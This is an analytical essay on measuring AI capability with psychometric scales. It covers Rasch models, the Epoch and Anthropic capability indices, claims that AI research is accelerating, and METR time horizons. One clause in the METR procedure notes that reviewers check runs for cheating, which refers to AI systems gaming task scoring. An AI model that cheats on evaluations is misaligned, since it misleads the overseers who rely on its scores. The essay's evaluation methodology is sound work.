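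Suppose three successive AI models have Rasch abilities of 0, 1.10 and 2.20, so progress looks steady. The same abilities written as Bradley–Terry strengths are 1, 3 and 9, and the second step is three times as large as the first. Conjoint measurement gives evenly spaced abilities only because it requires a scale on which ability and easiness are added. If ability is instead divided by difficulty, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the predictions are identical but progress accelerates on the resulting scale.

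Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, used this freedom on real tests. Harder questions had higher discriminations in all six data sets, but a suitable transformation of the ability scale removed the correlation, because stretching the upper end of the scale flattens the curves there. The finding that harder questions separate test takers more sharply therefore depended on the chosen scale as much as on the questions.

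The choice of curve for a single question only defines the ability scale, so it cannot be wrong. The Rasch model also claims that one scale gives every question the same curve, differing only in position, and the answers can refute this claim. But a good fit shows only that the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a term for the test-taker and a term for the question, not that a logit is a unit of ability.

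Theory does not require the logistic curve either. Perline and colleagues mention the cumulative normal curve as an alternative, and Lewis argues that other link functions can fit benchmark data just as well. The next table shows the gain in ability that each of two improvements on one question represents under three curves. The complementary log-log curve is asymmetric and approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%.

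| Link function | From 50% to 90% | From 90% to 99% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| Cumulative normal | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared across them. The second step is larger than the first under the logistic curve and smaller under the other two. An evaluator's conclusion that progress sped up between these scores therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

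### Whether ability is a quantity

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, questions whether mental abilities are quantities. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he accused psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, of assuming that they are without testing the assumption, and of disguising the omission. According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, his argument starts from the strict premise that nobody can measure an attribute without satisfactory evidence that it is a quantity.

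The levels of a quantity must add up as well as have an order, so that one level can equal the sum of two others. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, observes that textbooks on IRT usually list three assumptions: a single latent trait, answers that depend on nothing else, and a curve of a given shape relating the trait to the chance of a right answer. They leave out the assumption that the trait is a quantity, and researchers seldom reconsider it when a model fits badly. A good fit is weak evidence that the trait is a quantity, because test designers discard the questions that fit worst. Michell says that with enough effort they could assemble questions to fit any model.

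Michell also finds a paradox in the role of chance. If testers could remove all random error, each person would correctly answer every question up to some difficulty and none beyond it. This pattern, called a Guttman scale, orders people and questions but gives no information about the gaps between them. Removing error would therefore make the gaps impossible to measure, whereas in other sciences it improves measurement. Michell compares this to planets that an astronomer seems to see around a star through a haze, but that vanish when the haze clears. The best-of-three match is similar, since the log-odds gap between the players depends on how much luck the format allows.

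Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that almost no real test forms a Guttman scale, so a workable theory has to include error. They describe the Rasch model as conjoint measurement with error added. They also argue that researchers do test the assumption of quantity, since they regularly reject IRT models that fit badly. Such a test checks this assumption together with the model's other assumptions, but scientists never test a hypothesis in complete isolation.

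They also reply that a trait can be a quantity even if the questions do not behave additively. For example, the most intelligent test takers might look for a more complicated answer to one question than the tester intended, making that question harder than another for them but easier for everyone else. The answers could then violate double cancellation even if intelligence is a quantity.

Michell answered that the charge was against psychometricians, not their models, and that an experimenter who already accepts the other assumptions can test separately whether ability is a quantity. The test in the later article compares an abler person's chance on a harder question with a less able person's chance on an easier one, like the 70% and 65% in the table of invented chances. When the abler person has the easier question, order alone determines who has the better chance, so the comparison gives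 no information about the size of the gaps. Michell considers even this test second best, and thinks convincing evidence would need a theory of what makes one question require, say, exactly twice the ability of another.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that IRT models can fail, but their defence does not support the claim that one AI system has twice the ability of another, because a version with transformed abilities and a matching curve passes every test of fit that the original passes. The psychologist Susan Embretson offers a narrower defence: when data fit the Rasch model, equal differences in ability between people correspond to equal differences in their log-odds of solving the items. Michell reports this defence but rejects it as a reason to believe that ability is a quantity. It does allow an evaluator to say that one system has three times the odds of another on questions like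 these, but not that it has three times the ability.

### Mokken scaling and Lewis's dilemma

Robert Mokken proposed a less demanding model in 1971. Mokken scaling assumes that the chance of success on each question rises with ability and that the curves of different questions do not cross, but it assumes nothing else about their shape. With it, an evaluator can rank both models and questions but cannot measure the gaps between them. The invented chances for Strong, Middle and Weak satisfy these assumptions, even though no additive scale fits them. Two questions with discriminations of 0.5 and 2 violate the assumptions because their curves cross.

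The statistical model can still fail even if it assumes no particular shape for the curve. Vaintrob compared two Gemini models on FrontierMath, and each led on one of its two sets of problems. If each Gemini model had a single ability and every curve rose with it, the more able one would lead on both sets, apart from chance.

Lewis presents the choice between Rasch and Mokken as a dilemma. An evaluator can collect questions with equal discriminations, fit a Rasch model and obtain equal intervals. But those intervals measure the log-odds of answering those questions, and skill at answering mathematics questions may relate to skill at mathematics by any increasing curve. The evaluator can instead relax the assumptions until most of the data fit. The result is a rough guide to the wider skill, but it gives only an order. Lewis thinks two-parameter models have both problems, because they need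 a fixed curve to produce intervals and measure neither the odds on a given question nor the skill itself.

Selecting questions to fit the Rasch model makes the first option worse, since it can remove the questions that made a benchmark representative. But an evaluator can take a middle course by fitting several plausible curves and reporting the comparisons that hold under all of them. For example, under the logistic, normal and complementary log-log curves, going from 50% to 90% on a question is 2.9 to 4.6 times as large a step as going from 90% to 95%. Like the bound on how much a benchmark point can be worth, this approach works only if there is some reason to exclude more extreme curves.

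### A Rasch analysis of AI raters

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested the assumptions behind a scale. They had nine large language models (LLMs) rate up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions, which ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Earlier researchers had used Rasch methods to build the questionnaire from the ratings of 11,143 people. In the study's extended Rasch model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one equal the comment's hatefulness minus the sum of the question's difficulty, the rater's severity and a threshold for that answer. Rasch practitioners treat a poor fit as a sign of problems with the questions or raters, rather than adding parameters until the model fits.

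Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from the LLMs' ratings and another from people's. The two scales ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The questions about disrespect, attack and insult were also spaced similarly, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the LLMs' scale. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters but only 11% of the LLMs rated it as a call for genocide.

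Other checks found problems that ordinary agreement statistics would have missed. On the three most severe questions, the thresholds between answers were not in a consistent order, so a stronger answer did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment. The LLMs nevertheless agreed well with one another about violence. A single severity score per model was also too simple. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from it, and a joint test strongly rejected the hypothesis that all the departures were due to chance.

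Reversing the question order made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two adjacent answers, lowering the odds by factors of 1.31 to 1.84. An evaluator who reported an odds ratio between raters would have to state the question order.

### Stating a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Reporting an average score implicitly applies classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus random error and all questions as equally informative. Item response theory (IRT) replaces the true value with a latent ability that produces the answers. Cognitive diagnostic models instead list the separate skills a test taker has mastered. In Jo and Wilson's example, solving 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction, and the model allows for slips by those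 who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who do not.

The choice of theory affects which claims are possible. If one AI model has mastered addition and another subtraction, a diagnostic model gives them different profiles without ranking them, while an average or an IRT ability would still rank them or show a tie. Jo and Wilson do not consider any of these theories best for all purposes. They want evaluators to name the theory they use and justify it on an "Evaluation Card" published with the results.

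They also warn about applying models of human test takers to AI. Those models treat mistakes as random, but an AI model's errors can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings or the surrounding conversation. A benchmark typically includes only one wording of each question, so repeating the test does not average such errors out. Suppose a wording lowers one AI model's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 on every question and does not affect another model. The Rasch model would fit as well as before, and the effect of the wording would appear as a difference in ability.

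## Capability indices and claims that progress is speeding up

A single benchmark seldom shows several years of progress, because weak models score near its floor and strong models near its ceiling. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one longer scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers and outside evaluators now use such indices to argue that AI progress has sped up. That claim is cardinal because it compares the sizes of gains made at different times.

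### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They apply the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the logistic curve. The slope α_b is the discrimination parameter, and is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

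The software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues gave it 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. It can still compare two models that share no benchmark, through other models with scores on both sets of benchmarks. The software gets no release dates, so it doesn't assume the steady rise in capability over time that its estimates show.

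As in the Rasch model, the zero is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

As with Elo ratings, ratios of scores are meaningless, but comparisons of gaps between scores don't depend on the choice of anchors. In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, OpenAI's o1-mini has 2.16 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with any anchors.

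In its guide to the index, Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so "in theory, a 10 point jump should be equally 'impressive'" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model's score can also change when new results are added for other models.

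"Impressive" has no unit, so nobody can check the claim directly. Ho and colleagues are more cautious than the guide. They say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and they question how far we can trust intuitions about the distance between two models. A high score also does not mean a model is good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

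### What the robustness checks cover

Ho and colleagues refitted the model in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different anchor benchmark | Small changes in estimated capabilities |
| Random subsets of the benchmarks, 100 times | Median progress of 0.54 units a year (95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64), against 0.55 in the main analysis |
| Benchmarks that leading developers report, compared with ones they do not | Capabilities 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that chance could explain |
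| A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the logistic curve | An equally good fit (R² of 0.868 against 0.864) |

The random subsets are good evidence that the average speed does not depend on a few benchmarks. But they all come from the same collection, which is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, so comparing them can't reveal a bias in the collection as a whole.

The last check is less reassuring than it looks, because the two curves fit the scores about equally well but give different relative sizes for the same improvements. On the straight line, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, while on the logistic curve it is exactly twice as large.

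Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem, because it changes the spacing between neighbouring models more than the broad picture. As evidence, index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the index, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. But ranks would be a very poor measure of speed, because a developer that split one big release into 100 small ones would appear to have caused a burst of progress.

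### The same progress on three scales

Suppose a developer releases one model a year for four years, and the models score 120, 130, 140 and 150 on the index. The table also shows each model's score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 120, where 10 index points are worth one logit. The last measure is a time horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 5 index points, the rate Epoch observed at launch.

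| Year | Index | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 130 | 73% | 1 hour |
| 3 | 140 | 88% | 4 hours |
| 4 | 150 | 95% | 16 hours |
| Last gain ÷ first gain | 1 | 0.31 | 16 |

Each column is a monotone transformation of the others, so all three rank the models identically. Progress is steady on the index, slows to a third of its early speed on the benchmark, and rises to 16 times its early speed when measured in hours. Someone who says AI progress is accelerating has to say on which scale, and why that scale is the right one for the purpose.

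### The bend of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the leading models, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the estimated breakpoint in April 2024 and by 0.689 after it. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the factor of two they had set as their threshold for a detection. They also ran the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, not to establish them.

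Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021. According to its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch also found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first of these models, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

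Smoothly stretching a scale turns a straight line into a gradual curve, but does not usually produce a sharp bend at a particular date. The scale could explain such a bend only if something about it changed at about the level that the best models had reached in 2024.

Lewis argues that the benchmarks changed. Designers build tests that can tell current models apart, so tests and models evolve together. From 2024 onwards, many new benchmarks emphasised mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. This could have shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards what the newest models did best. The new benchmarks also discriminate more sharply between models, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values.

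Steeper benchmark slopes alone do not necessarily bend the trend, because the equation gives each benchmark its own slope. But this approach assumes that all benchmarks have the same basic curve and measure the same mix of skills, and Lewis doubts both assumptions. If they fail, a change in the tests can appear in the results as a change in the models.

Epoch found that the acceleration in the index also appears in a subset of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates an acceleration of 90% on the index in April 2024 and 40% in time horizons in October 2024.

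Lewis thinks these results fit the artefact explanation too. The one mathematics benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the later ones. The time-horizon tests also join an easier set of tasks to a harder one that probably discriminates more sharply. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly low slope and no such join, shows no bend. Lewis admits this is far from conclusive, and the lack of a bend in one benchmark could easily be due to chance.

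With slopes of 0.352 and 0.689, the distortion would account for the whole acceleration only if a unit gained after April 2024 represented about half as much capability as a unit gained before it. The steeper slopes make a distortion of that size conceivable but do not measure it, since the fit already allows for them. A smaller distortion would leave some acceleration, but by a factor of less than 1.95. The evidence therefore supports the claim that progress was faster after early 2024 better than the claim that it was twice as fast. If the tilt explanation is right, it is a mistake to call the acceleration general, because the models may have improved faster at mathematics and coding but not at everything.

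### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing that model's tests. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's data and Epoch's have few models and benchmarks in common, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

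The company measures acceleration with a slope ratio, calculated in four steps:

1. Take the highest AECI score that each Anthropic model reaches at any setting.
2. Keep only the models that beat every earlier one.
3. Choose one of those models as a breakpoint and fit a straight line to the scores on each side of it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference in the ratio comes from the later slope. In the second case, the later slope depends on one new model announced two months after the breakpoint. If the same model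 had been announced a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3.

The score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. The system card describes the ratio as relatively stable when whole groups of benchmarks or models are left out, but its conclusion says the degree of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Both statements can be true if these choices changed the size of the bend but not its direction.

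Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI research that compresses two years of progress into one, so the size of the speedup mattered. The ratios ranged from below two to above two. Anthropic accepted that the trend had steepened but concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model had not crossed the threshold. The main reason was that, in use, the model did not seem close to replacing research staff.

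Anthropic also argued that AI had not caused the bend. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Technical staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, since research also needs computing power. It added that the ratio measures past progress, so any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from older models. Anthropic's explanation of the bend therefore relied on evidence other than the ratio, and outsiders could not inspect much of that evidence.

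In the next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line through eight earlier frontier models, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 did not lower the slope ratio because step 2 excludes any model that scores below an earlier one.

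### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

By July 2026 Anthropic had reworded its threshold. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. This baseline makes the choice of starting date less arbitrary, but measuring a factor of two still requires a scale with equal steps.

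The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's central estimate is that progress on the AECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 and a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. Since this period starts at about the time of Epoch's bend, the acceleration is measured against the faster of Epoch's two rates.

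*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. All of these values are above 1, which indicates acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Cotra concludes from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, although the company had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold. An estimate of 1.9 is too close to two, and its range too wide, to settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Distorting the scale by a tenth would be enough to move the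 estimate past two.

The latest AECI figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) reads them as 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for an unreleased model, and says the gap is about as large as the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A commenter there adds that the related Claude Mythos 5.2 is listed at 177.12 in its system card, and that Fable 5.2 scores 173 on Epoch's public index.

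The commenter then applies the roughly six-point difference between the indices to the unreleased model, estimates its public score at about 180, and compares this with a forecast threshold of 183. This assumes that a point is the same size on both indices. Anthropic and Epoch fit their scales to different benchmarks, and one model scored on both is not enough to tell whether the units match.

Kaplan's main subject is another measure of progress, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike an index, loss does not depend on a choice of benchmarks, but it misses everything that later training adds. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3's capability score was much higher, at 149 compared with 127.

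### The precedent from school tests

Psychometricians faced this problem long before AI developers did. A seven-year-old and a fourteen-year-old cannot usefully take the same exam, so psychometricians use vertical scaling, which links the tests for different school years into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues link benchmarks. Depending on the linking method, the spread of pupils' scores can grow or shrink with age, and there is little evidence to show which result is right.

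The choice of scale can change conclusions that matter for policy. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined American reading scores from the start of kindergarten to third grade, a period when the gap between Black and white children appeared to grow. They applied transformations that kept every child in the same order. In one of their two national surveys, plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap, and in the other they greatly reduced it.

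Suppose a typical child in one group scores 20 on a reading test and later scores 60, while a typical child in another group scores 30 and later 75. The gap grows from 10 points to 15, but it shrinks on a logarithmic scale because the ratio of the higher score to the lower falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Although the second child reads better at both ages on either scale, the test scores alone cannot show whether the gap in reading ability widened.

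Capability indices start from weaker data than school tests. A school test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. Ho and colleagues had 38 benchmarks, treated each as a single question, and lacked scores for most pairs of model and benchmark. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their index, even though the models' answers would be the same.

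### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about size hold under any rescaling of the index that preserves the order of the scores, because they are not measured in index points. Ho and colleagues give OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, a capability score of 2.28, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, a score of 2.26. So Anthropic reached roughly the same level five months later. Squaring or exponentiating the scores would not change this five-month gap, but using a different set of benchmarks might.

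The same holds for the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. Ho and colleagues sorted models into narrow bands of capability and estimated how quickly the requirement fell within each. The estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold reduction a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Their main method gives about 6-fold, with a range of 1 to 50, but it assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The band method avoids that assumption but is less precise, and they trust it less because each band contains few models.

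A claim about acceleration always relies on some scale, but an evaluator can check it on several, as with link functions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) does this, and its main results keep their sign on three scales. Such agreement supports a claim about direction but not a single figure for size, which may differ on each scale.

Comparing developers would be another way to test whether the 2024 bend came from the scale or from faster progress. If the scale caused it, each developer's progress should bend at about the same score, regardless of when the developer reached that score. If progress sped up, the bends should occur at about the same date, even if the developers' scores differed. This comparison doesn't require assuming that index points are equal, but the result would be less clear because developers who follow the leader can learn from published methods.

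## Units taken from outside the test: human working time and task demands

Rescaling an index does not change months or amounts of computing power, because both are measured outside the test. Anchoring gives ability a unit in the same way. An evaluator looks for a property of the tasks that rises with their difficulty, such as the time people need to do them, and reports the value of that property at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If the property is working time, the result is in minutes instead of points.

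### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known anchor is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used it to define the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that can score the result.
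2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
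5. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the point where it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve has the equation

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t),

where t is human time in minutes, α is higher for stronger systems, and β sets how quickly a system's chances fall as tasks get longer. This is like the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, except that each AI system has its own slope. For an invented system with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the equation gives:

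| Human time | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | −2.4 | 8% |

This system's 50% horizon is 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, the task length at which its log-odds of success are 1.39, which is equivalent to an 80% chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the system spends on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success describes two-hour tasks as a group, not each task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares AI systems with newcomers to a project,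 such as freelancers or new hires, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

### What "three times the time horizon" means

Minutes form a ratio scale, so the claim "B has three times A's time horizon" is meaningful and stays true when minutes are converted to hours. It means that the tasks that B completes with a 50% success rate take people three times as long as those that A completes at the same rate.

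A claim about the ratio between two systems' time horizons has to include the success rate. Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, a ratio of 2.45. At 80% success, the ratio is about 1.4. The ratios would be equal if both systems' curves had the same slope.

A system with three times the time horizon is not necessarily three times as capable, and Lewis uses the same two systems to show why. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added another 426. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have advanced AI more than all previous work. Lewis concedes that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that estimates of horizons this long are very uncertain, but other pairs give similar results. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

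The step from 293 to 719 minutes is about 1.3 doublings, which is unremarkable. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes, so Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, was already about 6.2 doublings ahead of GPT-4.

Minutes form a ratio scale because durations add up. Two one-hour jobs done one after the other take two hours. A thousand one-hour maths problems would take one person 1,000 hours, but METR would count them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could work on them in parallel. METR wants the length of a task to indicate its difficulty, and difficulty does not add up as working time does.

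### Minutes or doublings

Lewis suggests that working time grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the worker's ability. An adult recalls a product from the multiplication table much faster than a child can work it out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question in mathematics that a doctoral student could answer far sooner. Few people would say that the student is better at mathematics than the other adult by as large a factor as the ratio of their times.

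Psychologists' data fit this idea. The logarithms of people's completion times roughly follow a bell curve, and a common statistical model treats a difference in ability as a multiplier on time. METR's human times vary similarly. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to provide the human times. A "two-hour task" could therefore take a different group of workers one hour or four.

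If Lewis is right, steady growth in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons. The exponential curve would then reflect how long people take on hard tasks more than any acceleration in AI. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each 6 percentage point increase in raw score.

The case for taking minutes at face value is that employers pay for labour by the hour. A system that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful, whether or not it is twice as intelligent. People's intuitions about ability might also be logarithmic, as their perception of loudness roughly is. Lewis takes this possibility seriously but thinks time horizons are only loosely linked to economic value, partly because measured effects on developers' speed have been small or unclear.

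When workers are paid by the hour, it makes sense to add up the hours of work that an AI system can take over, but a time horizon does not measure that total. If all of a firm's tasks take less than an hour, a rise in the horizon from five hours to twelve may make the system more reliable on them, but the firm has no tasks of five to twelve hours to give it. A firm with many ten-hour tasks could gain far more. The value of an extra hour on the horizon therefore depends on how long the user's tasks are.

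Counting in doublings also requires assuming that every doubling represents an equal gain in ability. METR's equation includes this assumption, because for a given system, doubling the time a task takes humans always lowers the log-odds of success by β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their baseline was a version of METR's method in which all systems share one slope. This version had already outperformed the original method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

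They then replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible smooth curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t).

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can take almost any smooth shape, as long as difficulty never falls when human time rises. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline to each AI system, but this did not improve on the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian gave all 26 systems the same spline, so every system's results help determine the spline's shape.

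Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and allows related tasks to be harder or easier as a group. It also allows for similar results on repeated attempts at the same task. When a system attempted a task several times, it always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Repeated attempts therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

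The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, even though some take people 15 times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

This result depends less on the choice of link function than most comparisons of gaps do. Two equally hard tasks remain equally hard under any monotone transformation of the difficulty scale, and only an extreme transformation could make a small gap between tasks large.

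Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation to check that the flexible curve was not merely fitting noise. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. For each group, they fitted each model to the other four and used it to predict the results on that group. Keeping families together stopped a model from learning about a test task from a near-copy. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks.

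Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The correction therefore affects the middle of METR's chart more than its latest points. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

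They also found that METR's chart may measure something other than working time. In their second model, each AI system has a Rasch ability, the α in the equation. After they chose the best-fitting unit and zero, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. METR's straight line distorts the conversion to minutes between 2 and 30 minutes, but a system's ability depends on its results across all the tasks. Equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart are therefore close to equal steps in log-odds, even where the labels in minutes are inaccurate.

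Nguyen and Fithian offer five questions for judging any anchored scale:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the evaluator wants to know about?
2. Are one number for ability and one for difficulty enough to describe the results?
3. Does the outside quantity have the same objective meaning on every task, and did the evaluator measure it well?
4. Does the quantity predict which tasks AI systems will fail?
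5. Does an equal change in the quantity mean an equal change in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They assume the first three answers are yes and test only the last two. On METR's tasks, human time predicts success well overall but poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which is also why doublings differ in size.

### Errors in the human times

The third question matters for METR's data because 29% of the tasks lack a valid measured human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

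The trend is more reliable than the individual figures because horizons are measured on a ratio scale. If METR's workers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be doubled, but the ratios between horizons and the doubling time would be unchanged. Both would change if the size of the error, as a proportion of the correct time, varied with task length. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger workers to harder tasks, which the available data cannot rule out.

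Such an error is most likely among the longest tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other 26 times are estimates, and people may misjudge the length of a two-day task by a different factor than that of a two-hour one. METR also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

### Work where time predicts success poorly

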